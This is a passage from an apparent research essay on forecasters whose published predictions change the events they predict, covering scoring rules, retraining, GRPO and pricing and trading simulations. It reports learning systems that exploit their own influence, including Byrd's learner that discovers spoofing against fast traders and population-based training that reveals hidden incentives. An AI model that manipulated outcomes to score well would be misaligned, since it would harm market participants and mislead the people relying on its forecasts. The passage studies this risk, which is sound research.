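Some consumers change their response based on the forecaster's record. Traders who used RavenPack reacted more strongly in industries where its ratings had recently been accurate. A one-standard-deviation increase in past accuracy nearly doubled a rating's effect on prices over the first five seconds. Von Beschwitz and colleagues couldn't tell whether the programs learned this themselves or people updated them. In either case the response rule changed, so a predictor that relied on an old estimate would misjudge its own influence.

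### Evidence from repeated interaction

Repeated interaction can also supply the missing variation, as Cheng and colleagues showed. For the service, write x for the state of the market and u for the published forecast. Their model is then

x(t) = f(x(t − 1)) + g(u(t − 1)) + ξ(t)

u(t) = h(x(t)) + r(u(t − 1)).

The market's state depends on its previous state, the previous forecast and a random disturbance, ξ. The new forecast depends on the new state and the previous forecast. The aim is to find differences in g, the effect of the forecast.

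Their first theorem requires two successive disturbances, each able to push the state to any value. The earlier one changes a forecast, and part of that change carries over into the next forecast. The later one changes the next state independently. As a result, the same state can occur with different forecasts. If all the relationships are linear, a longer record can replace the second disturbance.

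Automated consumers meet some of these conditions better than people do. In the model, a forecast takes effect only on the following step, and a program that finishes selling by noon has finished reacting before the next morning's forecast. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that traffic may take hours to settle after a new navigation model appears and that loan applicants may take years. A fixed program also meets the requirement that g stay constant, at least until somebody edits the code. A seller that can run out of the asset doesn't meet it unless the recorded state includes how much it has left.

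Other conditions concern the forecaster, and a faster consumer doesn't help with them. Each forecast must depend partly on the previous one. If a service starts from scratch every morning, the method fails however long the record is. Continual training can provide this dependence. Cheng and colleagues describe a recommender system that adjusts itself by a small step after each outcome. Its new output is a weighted average, perhaps 80% its previous output and 20% the latest observed behaviour. A predictor that learns from every outcome may therefore create some of the variation that makes its own effect identifiable.

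The first theorem still holds with a hard threshold, because it doesn't assume that g is smooth. The guarantee for finite data no longer applies, because it requires a small change in the forecast to have a small effect. The estimator used for that guarantee sorts forecasts into bins, and a bin from 0.45 to 0.55 would average mornings with a sale and mornings without one. Putting the edge of a bin at 0.5 would solve the problem, but requires knowing the threshold in advance.

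The amount of data can also be a limit. In one of Cheng and colleagues' simulations, a user's rating of an item depended on the topics of the last three recommendations. With 751 steps of data, controlling for all three steps of history left four or five of about 27 possible histories with no cases of the recommendation under study. Controlling for one or two steps left no gaps, and the two estimates were close. Cheng and colleagues estimate that if controlling for one step of history requires n observations, controlling for K steps requires about n to the power of K. Frequent forecasts help, since 751 steps take two years at one a day and half a day at one a minute, but the market must also receive enough new disturbances during that half day.

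### Changing a market while learning about it

A forecaster that changes its data can make other things harder to learn. *Performative Learning Theory* considers a developer who trains a model on a sample of people who react to its forecasts. The paper bounds how much worse the model can do on the original population than the best available model. The bound grows with the share of the sample that reacts, and more data can shrink it to zero only if that share also shrinks to zero. If the whole population also reacts, the worst case is that the sample fulfils the forecasts while the population does the opposite.

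An illustration with German employment records shows that even a small reaction can dominate the bound. Of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 (3%) changed in at least one recorded respect within 14 days. If those changes are treated as reactions to a model's forecasts, the bound allows the average loss in the population to exceed the training loss by up to 0.30. By comparison, forecasting 0.5 for everyone gives a loss of 0.69. Sampling error accounts for only 0.01 of the bound, and the reaction for the other 0.29.

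This trade-off concerns what the developer can learn about the population. The changed data are still useful for learning about the response, so the trade-off doesn't count against the idea that a large response is easy to learn. *Performative Learning Theory* recommends keeping the first model, which has the tightest guarantee, and using the later rounds to estimate how much of the population will react. A predictor that could profit from the seller needs this knowledge of the response.

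The estimate assumes that the developer can count who reacted. A navigation company can see which drivers changed their route, but a service that observes only closing prices can't tell which low closes the seller caused. To count those, it would need randomised forecasts, a usable threshold or another source of identification.

The bounds also assume, as the original theory does, a limit on how sharply the data can shift when the model changes. A hundred programs with evenly spread thresholds stay within this limit, but the automated seller exceeds it. The theory therefore covers the smooth responses that a threshold comparison does not detect, but gives no guarantee for the seller's abrupt response, which the comparison could detect within months.

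## Whether training on outcomes rewards the influence

Suppose the service has published forecasts on both sides of 0.5, so its records reveal the automated seller. The two correct forecasts, 0.3 and 0.9, have average Brier losses of 0.21 and 0.09. This difference can lead a predictor trained on those records to exploit the seller only if training scores each forecast against the outcomes that followed it.

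Each round of retraining replaces the forecast p with f(p), so a service that starts below 0.5 moves to 0.3 and stays there, while one that starts at 0.5 or above moves to 0.9. Only the starting point determines which forecast the service reaches, so retraining doesn't favor 0.9 for its lower loss.

A search over realised loss does compare the two. If the developers publish 0.3 on thirty mornings and 0.9 on another thirty, then keep the figure with the lower total loss, they will keep 0.9 more than 97% of the time. But the loss rises as the forecast moves up from 0.3, and only forecasts above about 0.55 do better than 0.3, so a search that tried only small changes would stay at 0.3.

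### Correct forecasts and best-scoring forecasts

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies this gap between being right and scoring well. A scoring rule is *strictly proper* if a forecaster who can't affect the event gets the best expected score only by reporting an honest probability. The Brier loss and the logarithmic score are both strictly proper. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the guarantee fails once the forecast can affect the event. For any strictly proper rule and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, some response curve has that probability as its only fixed point, yet a different forecast scores better. Under mild conditions, a smooth response curve drawn at random almost surely has no forecast strictly between 0 and 1 that is both correct and best-scoring.

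For the Brier loss, the reason is visible in the slope of the average loss at forecast p:

2(p − f(p)) + f′(p)(1 − 2p).

Here f′(p) is the steepness of the response curve. The first term is zero when the forecast is correct. The second comes from the forecast's influence and is zero only if the curve is flat at that point or the forecast is exactly 0.5. At any other fixed point, moving the forecast slightly in one direction lowers the loss. If the best-scoring forecast lies strictly between 0 and 1, the two terms cancel there, so its error equals the steepness multiplied by its distance from 0.5. In the biased-coin example, the optimal model forecasts 0.75 when the true probability is 0.725, an error of 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025.

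A steeper response gives a larger error. For the hundred programs with evenly spread thresholds, f(p) = 0.3 + 0.6p, and the only fixed point is 0.75, with a loss of 0.1875. The average loss is 0.3 − 0.2p², which falls as p rises to 1. The service would score best by forecasting 1, which would make the event's actual probability 0.9 and the loss 0.10. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated random linear responses with five possible outcomes. Across 948 of them, the distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities averaged 0.10.

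A different scoring rule can help somewhat. For events with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues construct rules that make the error arbitrarily small if the steepness of the response has a known limit. The rules become impractical because accuracy must count exponentially more at some probabilities than at others. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. None of this would protect the market from the automated seller, because its response is a jump, which has no limit on its steepness. Even a rule that keeps forecasts close to fixed points still favours some fixed points over others.

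### Live training that treats the outcome as given

Training methods differ in whether they respond to the second term of the slope. Suppose the service adjusts its forecast a little each evening by gradient descent. After publishing p and observing outcome y, the software calculates how (p − y)² would change if p changed and y stayed the same, even though the forecast helped to cause y. The result is 2(p − y), which averages 2(p − f(p)), the first term alone.

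Oesterheld and colleagues describe this as a *stop-gradient*, after the software command that blocks such a calculation from passing through a chosen quantity. If this kind of training converges, it reaches a fixed point, and which one depends on incidental facts such as the starting forecast. So live outcome training on published forecasts doesn't necessarily reward influence, even if the influence is large and visible in the records.

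Other methods include the second term. A *policy gradient* method samples forecasts at random and makes those that scored well more likely. It never calculates how the outcome depends on the forecast, but each score already reflects the forecast's effect on the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that such a method optimizes for the best-scoring forecast, not the correct one. The same is true of a method that tabulates the average score for each possible forecast and picks the forecast with the highest average, and of a search over training settings that keeps the setting with the best accumulated score.

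With the automated seller, a policy gradient method has to make the same large jump as any other search. With the hundred spread-out thresholds, any upward move lowers the loss a little, so small variations would be enough to find the improvement.

Prediction markets can behave more like gradient descent than like a search. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the equilibrium price stays close to a fixed point if each trader has little weight in the market. Such a trader can't choose the forecast that everyone else sees, so it does best by betting on what will happen given that forecast.

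### When retraining settles and when it cycles

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if the data are not too sensitive to the model. Their condition is ε < γ/β, where ε is that sensitivity, γ measures how strongly the loss curves, and β limits how fast its slope can change. For the Brier loss, γ and β are both 2, so any change in the forecast must change the event's probability by a smaller amount.

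The hundred programs meet this condition with a sensitivity of 0.6. A service that starts at 0.30 moves to 0.48, then 0.59, then 0.65, with each round removing 40% of the remaining distance to 0.75. The condition guarantees convergence but isn't necessary for it. The automated seller doesn't meet it, yet retraining settles at once because no round takes the forecast across the threshold.

When the response to a forecast is very weak, the choice of training method hardly matters. Perdomo and colleagues bound the distance between a stable model and an optimal one, and for the Brier loss the bound is twice the sensitivity. For a human crowd with f(p) = 0.30 + 0.01p, the bound is two percentage points, and the actual gap between the fixed point and the best-scoring forecast is only 0.2 of a point. For the automated seller, retraining and searching for the lowest realised loss can produce forecasts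 60 percentage points apart.

A self-defeating response can keep retraining from settling. If the buyer that supports the price steps in when the forecast reaches 0.4 instead of 0.5, the event still has probability 0.7 when the buyer stays out and 0.2 when it steps in, so there is still no fixed point. When the service publishes 0.7, the buyer steps in, the event happens on 20% of mornings, and the service retrains to 0.2. The buyer then stays out, the event happens on 70% of mornings, and the service retrains to 0.7. Perdomo and colleagues give an extreme version in which a forecast below one half makes the event certain and any other forecast makes it impossible, so retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

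Each training method handles the buyer differently:

| Method | What the service publishes | How often the event happens | Average Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | 0.7 and 0.2 in turn | 20% after 0.7, 70% after 0.2 | 0.435 |
| Very small gradient steps | Figures just above and below 0.4 | About 40% overall | About 0.24 |
| Search over realised loss | 0.4 every morning | 20% | 0.20 |

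The best score comes from reporting 0.4 for an event of probability 0.2. Small gradient steps instead keep pushing the forecast back across the threshold, and the upward and downward pushes balance when about 40% of the forecasts are below it. The event then happens on about 40% of mornings, so an auditor who grouped all these forecasts together would call them well calibrated, although none of them matched the event's probability that morning.

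### Resolved questions and live ones

Most published work on training language models to forecast uses events that had already resolved, so the model couldn't affect them. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a model on 10,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with the Brier loss as a penalty. They collected the questions and their final outcomes before training began, so f(p) was flat. They call the training online because it used each question once, in date order. They also estimated what the trained model would have earned by betting at recorded prices, but those hypothetical bets couldn't move the market.

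In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used 5,120 resolved events, hid all news published after each forecast date, and lowered the Brier loss on a set of Metaculus questions from 0.247 to 0.179. They trained for a fixed period and did not choose among versions by their results. They say they are exploring feedback from a deployed model, but their experiments don't include it. In *ALPHABET*, by Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a model forecasts each of 1,028 resolved events from several dates before the event ended, searching an archive of the news available on each date. All the forecasts for an event are scored against the same outcome, which is harmless as long as the outcome is already fixed.

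*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) describes a system that trains a model on live questions. Each daily cycle starts at 20:00, when the system gives the model questions that should resolve the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall between 84 and 85°F. The system draws on 72 websites, generates about 2,000 candidate questions a day and keeps 500. The model must search the web at least once before it gives a probability, and it makes four separate attempts at each question.

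At 20:30 the next day, the system looks up the answers, computes a reward equal to minus the Brier loss, and updates the model. On average, about 36% of the questions have no retrievable answer by then, so the system drops them, leaving roughly 320 scored questions a day. After eight days of training, three small open-source models had generally become more accurate and better calibrated.

This is fully live outcome training, since the model learns from forecasts it made before the events resolved. It also has the fast feedback that the argument about automated consumers requires. But Han and colleagues describe only storing the forecasts until the answers arrive, not publishing them or letting anyone act on them. Without such a step, the forecasts can't affect the outcomes, so the experiments provide no evidence that a model influenced an event. Even published forecasts couldn't change many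 of the outcomes in the question set, such as the temperature in Dallas.

A developer could turn this arrangement into the running example by sending one of the four forecasts to customers, without changing the training code. If the same consumer rule applied to many of the questions, a single day's 320 outcomes could contain enough cases to reveal an effect as large as the seller's.

Some developers avoid outcome rewards for other reasons. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) criticises them as delayed and noisy, since a lucky guess can score well and a well-supported forecast badly. The alternative is to reward the research process according to a *rubric*, a list of criteria for good forecasting behaviour. A rubric that doesn't mention the outcome gives no direct credit for influencing it. But if developers chose the rubric by how well the resulting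 forecasts scored after publication, the influence could still affect training through that choice.

### Several forecasts and one outcome

A single outcome is a noisy measure of a forecast's quality, so recent systems compare several forecasts of the same event. *Future-as-Label*, *ALPHABET* and *FutureWorld* all use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a policy gradient method. The model makes a group of forecasts for one question, and the training software subtracts the group's average reward from each forecast's reward to get that forecast's *advantage*. Training makes forecasts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

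Ye and colleagues prove that subtracting the average shrinks the expected update without changing its direction. Their proof assumes that the outcome doesn't depend on the forecasts, as with resolved questions. The assumption fails if the service publishes one forecast from the group and a consumer acts on it.

The following calculation of what happens then does not come from a published source. Call the forecasts p₁, p₂ and so on, and suppose the service publishes p₁. The event then has probability f(p₁), and the same outcome y determines every reward in the group. The reward for forecast pᵢ is −(pᵢ − y)², or −pᵢ² + 2pᵢy − y². The last term is the same for the whole group, so it disappears when the software subtracts the average. The expected advantage of the published forecast is

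−(p₁² − mean of p²) + 2f(p₁)(p₁ − mean of p).

Suppose the group contains two forecasts, 0.9 and 0.3, and the service publishes 0.9. The mean of p is 0.6 and the mean of p² is 0.45, so the expected advantage of the 0.9 forecast is −0.36 + 0.6f(0.9). This is +0.18 if the seller reacts and the probability rises to 0.9, and −0.18 if there is no seller and the probability stays at 0.3.

0.3 also has an expected advantage of +0.18 when the service publishes it, so the advantage of 0.9 does not show that the seller has turned a penalty for exaggeration into a reward for influence. If the service tosses a coin to decide which of the two to publish, neither gains on average, even though 0.9 has less than half the loss of 0.3 when each is published. A more predictable event improves every score in the group through the y² term, so it gives no member an advantage over the others.

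In larger groups, training favours the majority forecast. Suppose three of four forecasts are 0.3, one is 0.9, and the service publishes one at random. It publishes 0.3 three times out of four, so the forecast of 0.9 scores worse on average. If three of the four are 0.9, the forecast of 0.3 scores worse. Training therefore strengthens whichever fixed point the model already forecasts most often, much as retraining does. With the buyer that steps in at 0.4, the published forecast tends to score worse than the others in its group. In a group of 0.7 and 0.2, whichever one the service publishes has an expected advantage of −0.125.

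Subtracting the group average produces, up to a constant factor, the zero-sum score that Hudson designed to cancel shared effects. Developers adopted this subtraction to reduce noise, so they may have unintentionally removed much of the incentive to exploit influence.

The original version of GRPO contains another step, however, which divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group of two, this turns every advantage into +1 or −1. The forecast of 0.9 gets +1 whenever the event happens and −1 whenever it doesn't:

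| Published forecast | Does the seller exist? | Probability of the event | Expected advantage of 0.9 | After the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Yes | 0.9 | +0.18 | +0.8 |
| 0.9 | No | 0.3 | −0.18 | −0.4 |
| 0.3 | Yes | 0.3 | −0.18 | −0.4 |

When the seller is present and a coin toss decides which forecast to publish, a forecast of 0.9 now gains 0.2 on average. The division has restored the preference for the more predictable fixed point.

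This agrees with what the division does when forecasts have no influence. Ye and colleagues prove that the division can shift the probability a model learns to report. In their experiments, it worsened both the Brier and the logarithmic scores but left accuracy about the same. In 2025 experiments by Turtel and colleagues, a model trained with the division placed 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% for a model trained without it. Several developers have since dropped the division to improve calibration, which also weakens the incentive to make events more predictable.

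The cancellation also depends on every forecast in the group facing the same outcome. If the developers run two copies of the market and publish 0.9 in one and 0.3 in the other, the average losses are 0.09 and 0.21. Comparing them gives the 0.9 forecast an advantage of +0.06 and the 0.3 forecast an advantage of −0.06. Training still favors 0.9 if the software subtracts an estimate of the reward based only on the question, because that estimate can't cancel the forecast's effect on the event.

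The result also depends on how the service combines its forecasts. If it averages a pair of forecasts, 0.9 and 0.3, it publishes 0.6 and the program sells. The forecast of 0.9 then has an expected advantage of +0.18, so training would push forecasts towards 0.9 whenever the pair disagreed. If the service averages one forecast of 0.9 with three of 0.3, it publishes 0.45, the program stays idle, and the forecast of 0.9 loses.

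### Selection outside the training loop

A training method that does not reward influence can be part of a larger process that does. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) demonstrated this with small simulations in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. In their terms, an incentive is present if some behaviour would improve performance. The learning method *reveals* that incentive if the learner would pick up the behaviour given enough capacity and experience. Changing the method can reveal a previously hidden incentive, even when the change seems harmless.

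In Krueger and colleagues' first test, a predictor forecasts two random numbers that both average zero, so the most accurate forecast for each is zero. But if the second forecast exceeds 0.5, the first number stops varying at the next step, which makes it easy to predict. Predictors trained with ordinary gradient descent almost never exploited this. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which runs several learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often gave up accuracy on the second number to make the first more predictable. Both setups measured performance by the same squared error.

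The second test used a game in which cooperating loses half a point immediately and gains a full point at the next step. The learners were meant to maximize only the current step's reward, so they should never have cooperated. Population-based training again produced cooperation. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, also produced it in three of five runs with no outer selection. Those learners usually repeated their previous action, so when they cooperated, they also tended to receive the point from having cooperated one step earlier. Their value estimates wrongly credited that point to the current action.

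Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose choices changed both readers' interests and which readers stayed. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate and sped up both changes. The speedup appeared only among learners with more than 60% accuracy, which suggests that weaker learners couldn't take advantage of the incentive.

As a remedy, they proposed rotating the learners among copies of the environment, so that one learner's influence would benefit the next learner there. This worked well in the two simple tests but not in the recommender simulation. Rotation wouldn't help with the automated seller, because the forecast and its reward arrive on the same day, before the learners rotate. The consequence-invariant training that Bengio and colleagues propose would prohibit this kind of selection.

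Current forecasting systems could acquire a connection between steps like the one in Krueger and colleagues' first test. *ALPHABET* scores each dated forecast separately, so an early forecast gets no credit for making later ones easier. Ye and colleagues leave adding such credit to future work. In training on events that have already resolved, this credit would only encourage better notes. If the service published each forecast and consumers acted on it, the same credit would reward an early forecast for pushing the event towards a more predictable result.

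### Reading the response rule

So far the predictor has had to discover the seller by trial and error, but a capable language model might read about it instead. Anyone can read the code of a smart contract on a public blockchain, loan agreements can state exactly how a rating changes the interest rate, and a vendor's manual may give its software's default threshold. A forecaster that searches the web before answering, as those in *FutureWorld* must, could find such a document on its first attempt.

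Knowledge of this kind avoids both the wait for outcomes and the identification problem. The proof that past records can't separate the effect of the forecast from that of the news applies to those records alone, and a published rule is additional evidence. But the rule gives only part of the response curve. From "Sell if the probability reaches 0.5", the model knows when the program will sell, but it still needs to know how much the program holds and how far a sale of that size would move the price. It might estimate these from public records of other large sales.

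Oesterheld and colleagues assume that the forecaster knows the response curve and ask what it would then report. They don't show how a model would acquire this knowledge or test whether language models use it, so their results describe an incentive rather than observed behaviour.

Knowing the rule is also necessary for honest forecasting. A model that didn't know about the seller might publish 0.5 after mildly bad news and be wrong by 40 percentage points. A model that knew would still have to choose between 0.3 and 0.9, and a request to forecast accurately doesn't determine which. It would choose 0.9 if it reasoned about its expected score, and 0.3 if it first estimated the probability without any forecast and then checked whether publishing that estimate would change the probability.

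Reading can therefore cause the large jump that gradual training could not. If a model moves from 0.3 to 0.9 because of something it has read, gradient descent won't move it back, since 0.9 is correct once published and the average correction there is zero. Under group scoring without the division, the result depends on how many of the model's attempts reason the same way. Training would suppress a single forecast of 0.9 among three of 0.3, but would reinforce 0.9 if most of the group had read the same document and drawn the same conclusion.

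## What learning algorithms have done when facing automated counterparts

The experiments closest to the automated seller come from pricing and trading, where learning algorithms set prices or place orders to make a profit and don't publish forecasts. No published experiment appears to have trained a forecaster on the outcomes of its own forecasts while varying how quickly and regularly automated consumers respond. Software did respond mechanically to a forecast in simulations by Hudson and by Krueger and colleagues, but both simulations tested the training method, not the response.

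Prices and orders are comparable to forecasts to some extent, because other software reads them and acts, and the learner has to work out the response from the results. The main difference is that a profit-seeking algorithm gains directly from any influence it finds, while a predictor scored on accuracy may not. These experiments are therefore better evidence on whether an algorithm can learn a mechanical response than on whether training would reward a forecaster for learning one.

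### Two sellers with the same algorithm

Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, simulated two online sellers that learn by trial and error. Each chooses among 91 prices, from $0.10 to $1.00, and sees only its own profit. A seller that charges p while its rival charges r sells

0.48 − 0.9p + 0.6r

units, which cost nothing to make. If each seller charges the best price given what the other charges, both charge 0.40 and earn 0.144 per period. This is the competitive price. A single owner of both products would charge the monopoly price, 0.80, and earn 0.192 on each. Two separate sellers have a reason to undercut that price, because a seller whose rival charges 0.80 can earn 0.256 by charging about 0.53.

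Both sellers use an *upper confidence bound* (UCB) algorithm. For each price, it takes the average profit so far and adds a bonus, which is larger for prices it has seldom tried. It then charges the price with the highest total. Hansen and colleagues added random noise to the profits, with signal-to-noise ratios from 1/10 to 10. At 1/10, the noise could add or subtract as much as 10 from a profit of less than 0.3. They ran each version 500 times for 2 million periods and looked at the last 1,000:

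| Signal-to-noise ratio | Median price | Runs in which the two prices ended within one cent |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 0.47 | 3% |
| 1/5 | 0.45 | 4% |
| 1/2.5 | 0.48 | 7% |
| 1 | 0.64 | 25% |
| 2.5 | 0.70 | 54% |
| 5 | 0.74 | 64% |
| 10 | 0.75 | 69% |

Prices rise from near the competitive level towards the monopoly level as the noise falls. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the sellers reach the high price by mistake, so the rise may not show that a cleaner response is easier to exploit.

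With little noise, two copies of the same algorithm earn similar profits and change their prices together. If the rival's price r always equals the seller's own price p, the formula for sales becomes 0.48 − 0.3p. A seller that raises its price by 10 cents then loses 0.03 in sales, whereas it would have lost 0.09 if the rival had kept its price the same. The most profitable price on this flatter line is 0.80. With more noise, chance differences in profit lead the two algorithms to try different prices at different times, so each can estimate the effect of its own price more accurately.

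In the extreme case of two possible prices and no noise, it has been proved that the sellers choose the same price in every period after the second. Each algorithm tries each price once in the first two periods, and whether the sellers use the same order or opposite orders, their records end up identical. The share of periods in which they charge the low price shrinks towards zero, even though the low price would earn either seller more whatever the other charged.

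At low noise, the sellers' market is almost perfectly regular, but the algorithms still learn the wrong response from it because neither one's price varies independently of the other's. This is the problem raised in the identifiability objection. Two forecasting services built on the same model would misjudge their influence for the same reason.

### A rival that copies every price

In a second experiment, only one seller learned. The other followed a fixed rule and matched the learner's price within the same period, which makes it the closest counterpart to the automated seller in this research. The learner's median price was 0.65 at the noisiest setting and 0.80 at the quietest. At every noise level, that price was statistically indistinguishable from the one a single owner of both products reached with the same algorithm.

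This time the high price is correct. When the rival always copies, sales follow 0.48 − 0.3p, and the best price is 0.80. The algorithm never saw the rival's price or its rule, but it learned from its own profits to charge much more than the competitive price. Even at the noisiest setting, where two learners had ended at 0.47, it reached 0.65.

The effect of noise here matches what the sample-size argument predicts. Distinguishing a profit of 0.144 from one of 0.192 takes about 230,000 periods at each price when the signal-to-noise ratio is 1/10, and about 23 when it is 10. If the learner divided its 2 million periods equally among the 91 prices, it would have about 22,000 for each, so it isn't surprising that the noisiest runs stopped short of 0.80. The noise affects only the profits, and the copying rule is always exact, so the experiment doesn't show how well the algorithm would do against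 an erratic copier.

The copier's speed probably matters too. It reacts within the period over which the learner measures profit, so each recorded profit already includes the reaction. If the copier were one period late, a learner that cut its price from 0.80 to 0.53 would earn 0.256 before the copier followed. The first result after each cut would make the lower price look better than it is. Hansen and colleagues didn't test this, and they list sellers who change prices at different times as an open question.

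### The choice of algorithm

Hansen and colleagues also gave both sellers a simpler method called *ε-greedy*. In 99% of periods it charges the price with the best average profit so far, and in the other 1% it picks a price at random. The median price stayed at 0.41 or 0.42 at every noise level. Because the two sellers' random prices are independent, each learns how its sales respond to its own price alone. When a single owner set both prices, the method reached 0.79 or 0.80, so it can find the monopoly price when that is the right answer.

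Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2026), in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, tested more algorithms and more kinds of demand. They ran each combination ten times for 250,000 steps. Among the four main algorithms, prices were clearly above the competitive level only when both sellers used UCB, and those results varied a lot between runs. Pairs of different algorithms ended at or close to the competitive price. The effect of UCB was much weaker with more than three sellers.

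They also proved that *mean-based* algorithms end up at the competitive price, or very close to it, in three standard models of price competition. These algorithms hardly ever choose an action once its average reward is clearly below another's.

These results make it less likely that a typical mixture of pricing algorithms will drift into high prices. They are weaker evidence against the argument about automated consumers, because every seller in them is still learning, and each one's changes alter the problem the others face. A program with a fixed rule keeps the problem the same, so UCB facing the price copier is like a lone seller in an unchanging market and will find the best price given enough time.

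*Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) shows that high prices can also arise much faster and without UCB. The sellers first charge independent random prices for a while. Each seller then fits a straight line to its own past prices and sales, leaving out its rivals' prices, and charges the most profitable price according to that line. It refits the line after every period.

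If the sellers start with similar prices on the same side of the competitive price, they all first adjust in the same direction. This correlates their prices, which makes the fitted lines too flat, so each seller charges too much, much as the two copies of UCB did. Baek and colleagues prove that this correlation sustains itself. When all the sellers start from the same average price with very small initial variation, they eventually reach the monopoly price if that average is below the competitive price or above the monopoly price, and they stay where they started if it is between the two.

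Baek and colleagues repeated the exercise in a simulated rental market calibrated to Boston data, with 801 rental homes, each priced separately. Maximising joint profit would have raised rents by about 25%. When initial rents averaged 20% above or below the competitive level, most rents were above that level within five periods after sellers began using their fitted models, and rents levelled off after about 50 periods. More random variation in the initial rents weakened the effect. According to Baek and colleagues, two other 2026 papers found that sellers who keep making small, independent random price changes return to the competitive price unless something else links their prices.

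Each seller learns quickly because it assumes a simple shape for demand and has only a few numbers to estimate. Its estimates are wrong because its model leaves out the rival sellers. A forecaster could likewise settle on a wrong estimate of its own influence after seeing very little data.

Evidence from real shops is harder to interpret. Hansen and colleagues examined the two leading sellers of each of 830 popular products on Amazon, using prices that other researchers had collected every 25 minutes in 2014 and 2015. For many products, the two sellers' prices were either almost unrelated or almost perfectly correlated. The leading sellers tended to charge more relative to other sellers where demand was steadiest, judging by the flow of new reviews. This fits the simulations, but Hansen and colleagues didn't know the sellers' costs or algorithms, and they don't claim that their mechanism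 was the cause.

### A trading algorithm that misled fast traders

Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, put a learning algorithm into a simulated stock market with 1,000 slower automated traders and 10 fast ones. Half of the slower traders made random offers around a private valuation, and the other half traded when the price differed from their own estimate of the stock's value. The fast traders predicted the next small price movement from the order book, which lists the offers to buy and sell that nobody has yet accepted.

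The learner's reward was its trading profit minus a small charge for each request it sent to the exchange. A restricted version could only buy at the current price, sell or wait. An unrestricted version could take more kinds of ordinary actions, none improper on its own. After 10 simulated days of training, the unrestricted version had learned a form of *spoofing*, market manipulation that creates a false impression of demand. Nobody had told it to do this or described how the fast traders worked.

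To measure the behaviour, Byrd trained a detector on examples from a hand-written spoofing program. The detector gives a sequence of actions a score from 0 to 1. Byrd then used it in two ways to discourage spoofing, either by reducing the reward for a profitable trade that looked like spoofing or by making suspicious actions less likely:

| Version of the learner | Average profit per day | Detector score | Average daily result for each fast trader, leaving out the fastest |
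|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | $405 | 0.000 | −$1,776 |
| Unrestricted | $61,764 | 0.755 | −$756,587 |
| Unrestricted, with reduced rewards | $19,987 | 0.072 | −$86,130 |
| Unrestricted, with suspicious actions less likely | $21,871 | 0.043 | −$83,964 |

At the largest order size Byrd tested, shown in the table, the unrestricted learner made about 150 times as much as the restricted one. At other sizes, its average profit ranged from about $24,000 to $121,000 a day. Byrd's averages imply that the 10 fast traders together lost about $7 million a day. The learner received less than 1% of this, and almost all the rest went to the slower traders. An algorithm's profit can therefore be a poor guide to the harm its influence does.

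This is the clearest case of a learner discovering and exploiting a mechanical response. The fast traders were vulnerable because their rule used the order book, which the learner could alter. The fast trader closest to the exchange lost the least, about $215,000 a day, so speed in itself doesn't explain the losses. Byrd didn't vary the fast traders' speed or make their rules less regular, so the experiment can't separate the effects of speed and regularity.

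The learner also chose from only a short list of actions and saw the market as a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether it held any stock. Byrd had already used a hand-written strategy to check that those actions allowed profitable manipulation. A system that has to search a larger range of strategies would therefore probably need more than ten days.

The two guided versions partly support the view that training determines how a learner behaves, because they traded in the same market and scored far lower on the detector. But the fast traders still lost more than 45 times as much to them as to the restricted learner. Byrd counts a low detector score as success and acknowledges that the method can prevent only what the detector recognises. The losses suggest that the guided learners still gained from influencing the fast traders, perhaps in ways that looked less like the hand-written program.

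### Noise as a countermeasure

Adding noise may not stop an algorithm from finding its influence, even if a clean response helps it do so. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) show why in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. They simulated two speculators who know an asset's true value and use Q-learning to learn how much to trade. Large orders move the price against both speculators, so both would earn more if both traded less. They measured the speculators' profits on a scale from 0 (full competition) to 1 (a perfect cartel).

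In markets with many investors who trade without regard to new information, profits were high when there was little random trading, lower at moderate levels and high again when there was a lot. When there was little, the two speculating algorithms learned to hold back and to respond to an unusual price with a short period of heavy trading, which makes it unprofitable for either of them to stop holding back. To sustain this, each algorithm has to take into account how its orders affect later prices. In this case, having little random trading does help an algorithm learn about its influence.

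When noise is high, the speculators also hold back, but because of a learning error. If a large order loses heavily through bad luck, the algorithm stops placing such orders, so it never gets the results that would correct its estimate. Good luck has no lasting effect, because the algorithm repeats the order and its average result returns to normal. Dou and colleagues call this mechanism "artificial stupidity" and the other one "artificial intelligence".

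These speculators make their mistake at high noise, unlike the two UCB sellers, who made theirs at low noise. So high profits alone don't show that an algorithm has learned how others respond to it. In this market, a regulator who kept adding noise through random trades would first reduce the speculators' excess profits and then increase them.

Learning was also slow. Each experiment had 1,000 separate sessions, and each session ran until the speculators' strategies had stayed the same for a million periods. This took between about 20 million and 50 billion periods. A service that published one forecast a day would need about 55,000 years to reach the lower figure. Basic Q-learning is slow because it updates its estimate for only one combination of situation and action at a time.

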